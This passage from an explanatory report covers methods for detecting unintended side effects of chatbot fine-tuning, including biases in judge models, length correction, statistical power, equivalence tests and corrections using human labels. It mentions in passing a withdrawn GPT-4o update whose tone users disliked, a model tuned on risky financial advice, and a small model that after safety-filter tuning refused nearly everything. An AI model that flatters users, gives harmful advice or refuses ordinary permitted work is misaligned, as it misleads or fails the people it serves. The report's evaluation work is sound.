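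Comparing activations requires the weights of both models, so for a closed model such as GPT-5, only the developer or someone the developer has given access can do it.

### From research models to ordinary fine-tuning

Activation comparison may work much less well on ordinary fine-tuning than on the 33 research models. The researchers found that the kind of broad tuning used to make chatbots left little or no trace in the activations. They suspect the traces come from overfitting to training data on a single subject. When they mixed the data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject.

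This could make a tester miss real changes. In two of the three models tested, mixing in other text greatly weakened the trace but affected how well the model learned the planted false facts much less. A developer who adds pretraining text to prevent forgetting, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, might remove the trace while leaving a side effect in place.

Methods that read answers don't depend on this trace, and the undocumented tables in Gemini suggest that they work on commercial updates. They also found many differences after more ordinary training. When the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an average of 108 of 135 proposals passed. The tuned version reasoned step by step, as intended, but it also rejected harmful requests more consistently and was more supportive of human oversight. However, the comparison did not start from Llama's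 chat version, so any assistant training might have produced some of these changes.

### Whether users would care

A difference that reveals which model wrote an answer may not matter to the reader. Dunlap and colleagues' list identified the model more accurately than the prepared one, but both lists predicted which answer users preferred only about 61 percent of the time. Users' preferences also depended on the task. Humour made answers more popular in writing tasks but less popular in science and technical ones.

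User preference is an incomplete guide too, as the GPT-4o update showed. A tester also can't rank the importance of differences by how common they are. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, the judge detected a difference in the use of tables on 11.4 percent of prompts and harmful advice on only 3.4 percent, but the advice is much more likely to hurt someone.

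## Whether judge scores reflect quality or style

Fine-tuning nearly always changes the length, layout and tone of a chatbot's answers. A judge model that rewards these features for their own sake may report a gain or loss when the answers are as useful as before, or miss a real loss because the worse answers look better. For example, the model that Kempf and colleagues tuned on risky financial advice also gave much shorter answers. If a judge scored those answers as less helpful, the tester would not know whether they lacked something users needed or were just short.

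Defenders of judge scores can reply that human readers also like detail and clear layout, so a good judge should too. The objection holds only if judges reward style more than readers do, and whether they do varies greatly with the bias and the judge.

### The order of the answers

Judges differ widely in how much the order of two answers affects them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which swapping the two answers changed between 25 and 50 percent of verdicts. The paper tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders, and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50 percent. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4.

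With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the split between the two answer positions was 12.5 points away from even. If a tester always put the tuned model's answer in the position this judge favours, the tuned model would win about 62.5 percent of comparisons even if tuning had changed nothing. Asking the judge again would not reveal the problem, because Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time.

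A judge with a small average position bias can still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped, because it may favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had low average position bias on MT-Bench. But in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot replies containing advertising, swapping the order changed 27 to 32 percent of their verdicts on average, and up to 47 percent on some criteria. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, found that GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance, but that 24 of the 29 showed a significant position effect.

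The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from balance on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries of news articles, it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of the 908 comparisons where its verdict depended on the order.

Style can bring out a position bias that is otherwise absent. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges declared a tie whenever both answers were the same plain text, but the order of the answers affected their verdicts when one answer had formatting that resembled citations. A tester who checks a judge only on identical answers could miss this bias.

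### Length and layout

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured preferences for length and layout separately. He used 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and another set in which the same content appeared as plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bullet points or bold text. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one, so it runs from −1 to 1:

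| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The human readers preferred markdown less strongly than most of the judges did. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time. The sample is small, but the gap between the readers and those four judges is wide.

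A preference this strong could easily distort a side-effect test. The share of answers with a table rose by 13.2 percentage points between the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that Kempf and colleagues compared. If a judge favoured tables as strongly as Gemini 2.5 Pro favours markdown, and the answers were otherwise equally good, the newer version's wins would exceed its losses by 0.132 × 0.76, or 10 percentage points. That would give it a win rate of 55 percent with no improvement in content.

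The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers conflicts. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. These included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which strongly preferred the padded answers in Soumik's test. Soumik's test is more direct because the paired answers were meant to differ only in length, although some of the padding may have added useful detail. Norman's correlations are also suspiciously low. People tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge that usually agrees with people should show at least a modest correlation. The near-zero values may reflect how the correlation was calculated.

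None of the judges simply rewarded length. When Soumik truncated answers so that the longer version was more complete, all five chose the complete one in at least 88 percent of cases.

### Preference for familiar text

Judges may also favour text written by themselves or by related models. In early results from Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5 percent against GPT-4 Turbo, which still favours GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7 percent. But Mistral Large also scored the three other models about 7 points higher on average than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only around 6 points of the 13-point gap look like self-preference.

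A more recent check, *AgentLens* (2026), found that the choice of judge had a small effect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same coding work by both models. Changing the judge moved the scores by about 4 percent of the full range, and both judges preferred GPT-5.5's work.

In a side-effect test, both chatbots come from the same original model, so a judge's preference for that model's family should largely cancel out. But if the judge wrote the answers used for fine-tuning, the tuned model will sound more like the judge than the original does, and the judge may favor it for that reason. A tester can avoid this by using a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the training data.

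### Taking length out of the win rate

AlpacaEval's original win rate was very sensitive to length. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, and 64.3 percent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It first fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

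P(m beats b) = logistic[(θm − θb) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψm − ψb) × γx]

Here logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z). The first term is the difference in quality between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second term, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so going from long to very long matters less than going from short to long. The third term accounts for the difficulty γ of each instruction x, which may affect the two models differently.

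The second step sets the length term to zero and averages the remaining predictions. Suppose the two models are equally good, φ is 1, and the tuned model's answers are one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the predicted win rate is logistic(0.76), or 68 percent. Without the length term, it is 50 percent.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9 percent with the concise instructions and 51.6 percent with the detailed ones, a much narrower range than before. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and people's votes in Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 models, this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

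The correction can also hide a real loss in quality. In the same example, suppose the tuned model's answers are one standard deviation shorter because it leaves out steps that users need. The judge prefers the fuller answers, so the tuned model wins only 32 percent of comparisons. If it loses most often on the answers it shortened most, the regression attributes those defeats to length, and the corrected win rate is again 50 percent. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the tester wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long.

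They also showed that the correction can greatly inflate a score. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7 percent, but the corrected one was 25.9 percent. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the ordinary one. The correction might also inflate the score of a chatbot that fine-tuning had taught to reply with single letters.

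Corrected win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length in ordinary use. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent when only the requested length changed. The paper argues that the right length is often undefined unless the user specifies it.

A company would need to adapt the method for its own prompts. Dubois and colleagues estimated each instruction's difficulty from the results of more than 120 models, whereas a side-effect test compares only two or three. The tester could leave out the difficulty term and, as Dubois and colleagues suggest for other biases, add a term for formatting.

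### When a judge contradicts itself

A judge may give one answer a higher score and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 10,800 pairs of answers. Scores on a five-point scale conflicted with the direct comparison in 23 percent of pairs with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 28 percent with GPT-4o and 37 percent with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

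These figures include pairs in which both answers got the same score but one won the comparison, which may only mean the scale was too coarse. When Wang and colleagues used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, conflicts fell to 15 percent for Llama 3.1 70B but only to 23 percent for GPT-4o.

They also looked for contradictions among pairwise verdicts, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. GPT-4o produced at least one contradiction in 24 percent of sets of five answers. In many of these, A tied with B and B with C, but A beat C. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Adding up the judge's probabilities from both answer orders, instead of declaring a tie whenever the verdicts differed, reduced the rate to 6 percent.

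Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, came closer to the conditions of a side-effect test. Their evaluation suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers recorded how often a judge's verdict changed when they swapped the order:

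| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

The figures for people come from a sample of 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people. Scores and pairwise verdicts also conflicted much more often on hard pairs. GPT-5-Chat did best, but its scores and verdicts agreed in only 42 percent of cases.

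Feng and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to "situational preference", in which a judge changes its criteria depending on which two answers it sees. It might reward accuracy when comparing A with B, then warmth when comparing B with C. To test this, they had the judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers. Order-related inconsistency fell by 16 percent, and contradictions across each set of six answers fell by 11 percent. This supports their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained, and written criteria could also help for another reason, such as making the judge read more carefully.

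### A case where the second judge disagreed

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, tuned four chatbots to work with a safety filter that replaces risky answers with a refusal. In one version of the experiment, they rewarded the chatbots only for answers that the filter could classify with confidence. GPT-4.1 graded helpfulness from 1 to 4 before and after the tuning, and the researchers then repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The changes in the average grade were:

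| Model | GPT-4.1 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.73 | −0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.04 | +0.15 |

Both judges detected the sharp drop in helpfulness of the smallest model, which had started refusing nearly everything. They disagreed about the 7B and 9B models. A developer using only GPT-4.1 would have concluded that these were as helpful as before, while one using Gemini would have found a significant loss in both.

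The comparison does not show which judge was right. Gemini's grades for the largest model look odd, because it gave the original 14B model 2.22 and the original 0.5B model 2.37. A tester whose judges disagree should have people read the answers on which they disagree most.

Agreement with people's preferences is not enough to choose between judges. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people in 84 and 85 percent of MT-Bench cases without ties. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Llama was right in 66 percent of cases and Claude in 96 percent. If the concern is that a friendlier chatbot makes more mistakes, the JudgeBench result matters more.

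### What the remedies fix

Swapping the order of the answers removes the average advantage of either position. But if the tester counts every changed verdict as a tie, about 44 percent of close pairs would become ties with a judge like GPT-5-Chat, which could hide a small real difference. Swapping also doesn't correct for a judge's bias toward length or markdown, because the longer or formatted answer has the same advantage in both positions.

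Explicit criteria make judges more consistent and may make them agree more with people. Soumik combined swapping the order of the answers with a five-part rubric and step-by-step reasoning, and agreement with people's MT-Bench verdicts rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for the other three judges were smaller and not clearly distinguishable from chance. Some of the improvement may come from judges declaring more ties, since Soumik counted a tie as agreement when people had also declared one. The order of a rubric's score options and criteria can also affect judgments, so *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests rotating them so that each appears equally often in every position.

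Panels of judges help a little. On SAGE's hard pairs, combining three strong judges reduced order-related inconsistency by only 2 percent compared with the best of them, and combining three weaker ones reduced it by 4 percent. A panel can't remove a bias that its members share, and four of Soumik's five judges preferred markdown. Letting copies of one model debate the verdict made a small Qwen judge much less consistent, though it helped a larger one on hard pairs.

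A tester can also control for length and layout directly. Besides using the regression, the tester can remove the markdown from both sets of answers before the judge sees them. The tester can also tell the original model to imitate the change in style, for example by being concise, and have the judge compare those answers with the model's usual ones. If the judge prefers the usual answers to the concise ones as strongly as it prefers them to the tuned model's, style may explain the whole result. This only works if the instruction does not make the model leave out useful content, so the tester has to read some of the answers to check.

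Human checks are the best way to find out whether readers share a judge's preference for a style. But they are slow, taking about 10 minutes per hard pair in Feng and colleagues' study, and people disagree too. Raters also can't settle questions of fact unless they know the subject or look things up.

### When the style is the side effect

Removing style from a score is right only if the developer does not care about the change in style. Users of the withdrawn GPT-4o update complained about its tone, and controlling for tone would have hidden much of the problem. Length and formatting also affect users, since long answers take time to read and tables can be awkward on a phone or when software reads them aloud.

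If a company trained its chatbot to be concise, a length-controlled score can help show whether anything else got worse. If it trained the chatbot to be warmer and the answers also became shorter, the company should report the change in length even if the controlled win rate is 50 percent.

The tester can report the number of words, tables and bullet points in both models' answers, along with the fine-tuned model's win rate before and after controlling for length. If the win rate is 42 percent before and 50 percent after, the judge's preference for the original model is statistically linked to length. The company still has to find out from users whether they miss what the shorter answers leave out.

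## How small a change a judge score can reveal

Even a judge that ignores style can miss a side effect, because scores also vary by chance. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety tuning, then used MT-Bench to check whether it had become worse at conversation. GPT-4 gave the original model's answers an average of 7.85 out of 10 and the tuned model's answers 7.73, a fall of 0.12 points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a gain of 0.33 to a fall of 0.57. They reported no significant difference and concluded that the tuned model converses as well as the original.

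That conclusion is too strong. The interval includes both zero and a fall of half a point, so the test can't rule out a loss of that size.

### The smallest detectable change

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. This one extends 0.45 points, so the standard error is 0.45 / 1.96, or about 0.23.

For a fall to count as significant, the tester has to observe at least 1.96 × 0.23, or 0.45 points. If the true fall were exactly 0.45, chance would push the observed fall below that threshold half the time. To pass it in 80 percent of tests, the true fall has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

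smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × 0.23 ≈ 0.64

If the safety tuning had really lowered the model's score by 0.3 points, a test like this would have found a significant difference only about one time in four. If tuning had turned one answer in ten from an 8 into a 2, the average would have fallen by 0.6 points, and the test would still have missed the drop about a quarter of the time. On replies to follow-up questions alone, the average fell by 0.33 points, but the smallest detectable change there was 0.87.

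The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so to detect a fall of 0.2 points instead of 0.64, the tester would need about ten times as many prompts, roughly 800 instead of 80.

### Ratings and pairs that seemed to disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery also had two judges read both models' answers in 100 ordinary conversations from Chatbot Arena. The judges first said whether each answer, seen alone, was appropriate. They then saw the answers in pairs, in both orders, and chose the more appropriate one:

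| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's answers rated appropriate | 93% | 78% |
| Tuned model's answers rated appropriate | 88% | 69% |
| Pairs in which the judge preferred the original | 53% | 53% |
| Pairs in which the judge preferred the tuned model | 22% | 18% |

Both judges rated the tuned model lower in the single ratings, but neither fall was significant, and the researchers read this as no difference. However, the smallest falls the test could detect were about 12 percentage points with Claude as the judge and 17 with GPT-4. The single ratings are therefore compatible with the paired comparisons, which showed a clear preference for the original model. Yes-or-no ratings also can't show which of two acceptable answers is better.

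The analysis made the single ratings less sensitive than necessary. The published intervals match the formula for two separate samples of 100, although both models answered the same prompts. Under the McNemar test, which accounts for this pairing, the 9-point fall in GPT-4's ratings would have been significant if GPT-4 had given the two models different verdicts on no more than 21 of the 100 prompts.

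Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the preference in pairwise comparisons to style. After reading the answers, they found that the tuned model used fewer lists and less of the explanatory manner that chatbots learn from human feedback. They expect that training on more varied ordinary conversations would reduce the difference. Style probably explains part of the preference, since many judges strongly favour markdown. But in one of their examples, about avoiding diabetes, the tuned model also omits a detail that some users would want. It recommends only regular physical activity, while the original model recommends at least 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week.

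### Getting more from the same prompts

Some prompts are hard for both models and some are easy for both. If the tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt, much of this variation cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this and gives formulas for it. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores, r is the correlation between them and n is the number of prompts, the paired standard error is:

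SE = √((s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂) / n)

Suppose a test has 160 prompts, both standard deviations are 2 points and r is 0.5. Treating the scores as separate samples drops the last term and gives a standard error of 0.22 and a smallest detectable change of 0.63. Pairing reduces these to 0.16 and 0.44 without adding prompts. The gain can be larger if the models are very similar. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which pairing made a test several times more powerful.

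The tester can also collect several answers to each prompt and average their scores. In the example, the difference between the two models' scores has a variance of 4. Suppose 2.5 of this comes from randomness in the answers and grades, and 1.5 from tuning affecting some prompts more than others. Averaging five answers per prompt reduces the 2.5 to 0.5, which lowers the smallest detectable change from 0.44 to 0.31. Even unlimited answers would only lower it to 0.27, so after a few repeats the tester gains more by adding prompts. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. That would test the model under conditions its users may never see.

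Sampling several answers to each question matters most on short tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on sets of competition math problems and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. The highest figures are probably ranges (the gap between the best and worst runs), because independent sampling on a set of 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. A single run on such a set can still easily suggest a side effect that doesn't exist.

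A common mistake is to treat repeated answers to the same prompt as if they came from different prompts, which in the example would give a standard error of 0.07 instead of 0.11. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one. MT-Bench has a similar problem because its 160 grades come from 80 conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* avoids this problem by resampling whole questions in the bootstrap. It also cites Messing, who found that typical evaluation software gives standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. The true errors, and therefore the smallest detectable changes, would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

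### Variation between training runs

These calculations all concern one tuned model. If the company trained it again with another seed, the side effect might be larger or smaller.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned small models on general-purpose instructions, repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights fulfilled 73% or 82% of them, depending on the seed. Every tuned model was still substantially less safe than its original, so the seed changed the size of the effect but not its direction. If a side effect were smaller, the seed could determine whether a tester detects it.

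Fraser and colleagues also ran the test five times on the same model and found that the results generally varied more for tuned models than for originals. A tester who measures noise only on the original may therefore underestimate the noise in the tuned model's scores.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with only the seed changed and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar researchers usually quote. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on the short test RTE had a variance of 18.2 across five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points.

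If a is the standard error from the prompts, b is the standard deviation between training runs and k is the number of runs, the total error is:

SE = √(a² + b² / k)

With the paired error of 0.16 and a b of 0.15, the smallest detectable change is about 0.61 points for one run and 0.48 for five. With a single run, adding prompts cannot bring it below 0.42. A company that only has to decide whether to release this one model can leave out b.

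### Showing that nothing important changed

A non-significant result can't show that a model is unchanged, since a small enough test will almost never find a difference. An *equivalence test* can support that claim. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter, such as 0.3 points. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a fall that large and a rise that large. If the data rule out both at the 5 percent level, the tester can report that any change is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely between -0.3 and 0.3 points.

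For the MT-Bench result, the 90 percent interval is 0.12 ± 1.645 × 0.23, or −0.26 to 0.50. It extends beyond the 0.3 margin, so the test does not show equivalence. A *non-inferiority test* checks only whether the tuned model is worse by more than the margin, so it suits a company that would welcome an improvement. This test also fails here, because the interval includes drops of up to 0.50.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support, so readers can decide whether it is tight enough. Using that method, Ackerman and Panickssery could have reported that the tuning lowered the MT-Bench score by at most about half a point.

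A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Four models had a significant difference between the languages, but the largest was 4.8 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), people rated two models on a five-point scale. The 90 percent interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero but lies within the chosen margin of 0.25.

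These results depend heavily on the margin. One rule of thumb mentioned in the audio paper sets the margin at half the standard deviation of the ratings, although the paper chose a stricter margin. If MT-Bench grades have a standard deviation of about 2, this rule would allow a change of 1 point, and the safety-tuned Llama would pass easily. But a model might also pass if fine-tuning had ruined one in seven of its answers. A margin based on the size of change users would notice is easier to defend.

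The tester also has to choose the margin before seeing the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which tests compressed models, reports choosing its 3-point margin afterwards. Two of its three adjusted p-values for non-inferiority were 0.051, so a slightly wider margin would have turned two failures into passes.

Equivalence also requires many prompts. For an 80 percent chance of passing when nothing has changed, the tester needs:

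n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance of the paired difference / margin²

With a variance of 4, a margin of 0.3 points requires about 380 prompts, and a margin of 0.1 requires more than 3,400. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined a published claim that two methods performed the same. It calculated that showing they performed within 2 percentage points of each other would take 2,730 test items, nearly three times as many as the original evaluation used.

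Even with enough prompts, two models will look equivalent if the judge can't detect the difference between them. The tester can check for this by including known changes. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an earlier study by Kaplan compared two samples from the same model, which should show no change, and also included known changes that the test should detect. For a helpfulness test, the tester could remove a necessary step from some of the original model's answers and see whether the judge's scores fall.

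### How judge errors shrink a difference

Suppose a judge labels each answer good or bad. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly good answers that it labels good, and its *specificity* is the share of truly bad answers that it labels bad. If θ is the true share of good answers, the share that the judge labels good is on average:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones. If 80 percent of the original model's answers are good, the judge accepts 78 percent of all its answers (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). If only 70 percent of the tuned model's answers are good, the judge accepts 72 percent (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3), so the measured drop is 6 points when the true drop is 10.

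The measured fall is the true fall multiplied by *Youden's J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is 0.6 here. Because the measured fall is smaller, the tester needs about 2.8 times as many prompts (1 / 0.6²) to detect it.

This assumes that the judge makes the same errors with both models, which may not be true. If fine-tuning makes bad answers sound more confident or more sympathetic, the judge may accept more of them. If its specificity is only 0.5 on the tuned model's answers, it accepts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78 percent, the same share as before, so adding more prompts will not reveal the fall in good answers.

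### Correcting the score with human labels

If people label some of the answers, the tester can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solve the equation for θ. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

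For the original model, this gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 80 percent, as it should.

The interval has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the judge has read n answers and people have labelled m₁ good and m₀ bad ones, then, writing q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the variance is approximately:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

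Lee and colleagues' full formula includes small adjustments for short tests. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 human labels of each kind, it gives an interval of 71 to 91 percent for the original model, which is too wide to separate 80 percent from 70. Judging more answers hardly narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

The correction works when its assumptions hold. In 10,000 simulated tests for each of 21 true accuracies, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained it, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error roughly cancelled out.

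People could also measure the share of good answers by labeling them directly. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge score can be more precise than the same number of human labels used alone only if the judge is accurate enough. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 0.85 when half the answers are good, which is the best case, and about 0.89 when 80 percent are good. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena data, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval.

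*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, makes better use of the labels. It starts with the judge's score on the full test, then adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled answers. A refined version, PPI++, starts with the human labels:

θ = human score on labelled answers + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

Suppose people accept 80 percent of the labelled answers, while the judge accepts 76 percent of the labelled answers and 78 percent of the unlabelled ones. The unlabelled answers seem slightly better, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate rises from 80 to 81 percent. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is nearly useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

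Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing, and that PPI++ is more precise still. For the judge in the example, with people labelling 490 randomly chosen answers and the judge reading a very large number of others, the 95 percent margins of error for the original model are:

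| Method | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±5.0 |
| Human labels alone | ±3.5 |
| PPI++ | ±2.9 |

To reach ±2.9 points without the judge, people would have to label about 740 answers.

Real judges may be less useful than this one. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 on three sets of human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with other chatbots. Youden's J for the judges ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46. With a tenth of the votes (about 45) as labels, the 90 percent intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, too wide to be of much use. The 45 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges added no precision.

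The advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction over PPI is that the labelled answers can contain a different mix of good and bad from the test. PPI requires them to be a random sample of the answers under test, which is easy to arrange in a side-effect test because the tester has all the answers and can choose which ones people label. PPI also works directly with ratings from 1 to 10. The Rogan–Gladen method would require estimating 90 probabilities, to cover every possible rating for each true rating.

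### When two models share a correction

A company may already have labels for its original chatbot and want to apply the judge's sensitivity and specificity from those labels to the tuned one. The corrected difference between the models is then the raw difference divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). This is valid only if the judge has the same error rates on both models.

In the example, the judge's specificity fell to 0.5 on the tuned model's answers, which hid the whole loss. The shared correction can't recover it, because it divides the difference in judge scores by 0.6, and that difference is zero. If specificity fell to 0.4, the judge would accept 81 percent of the tuned model's answers, and the correction would turn a true fall of 10 points into an apparent gain of 5.

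Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the 717 biology questions in MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. Two judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' errors and the rest to compare the models. Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but most of the estimates of its lead were wrong:

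| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, with separate labels | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The difference in raw scores already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made the error much larger. This correction divides by a positive J, so it can't change the sign. PPI++ gave the correct sign but overestimated Gemma's lead.

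The judges' errors differed greatly between the two models. Mistral Large rejected 25 percent of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1 percent of Qwen's, and its J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Some of the rejections may have been fair, since a model can choose the right option for bad reasons, but in that case the judge was measuring something other than accuracy.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, as it did in biology, the models should not share a correction. An interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that a shared correction is safe. On the mathematics questions, the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and Fiedler found no significant difference in J. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with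 the other, both significant differences.

Gemma and Qwen come from different companies, so a judge's errors may differ more between them than between an original chatbot and its tuned version. But fine-tuning often changes the length and tone of answers, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such features can alter a judge's errors. They suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, which would require more labels.

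The safest design is to have people label answers from both models, which doubles the cost. With 100 random answers from each model in the running example, the smallest detectable difference in J would be about 0.4, twice the drop in J that hid the whole 10-point fall. With 490 from each, it would be just under 0.2. At $1 per judgment, the rate Zheng and colleagues paid, those 980 labels would cost about $1,000. If each label took 10 minutes, as hard pairs did in Feng and colleagues' study, they would take about 160 hours. A company that can't afford this can still publish the raw scores, but it should describe them as the judge's verdicts, not as the share of good answers.

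## Whether single-turn results hold in longer conversations

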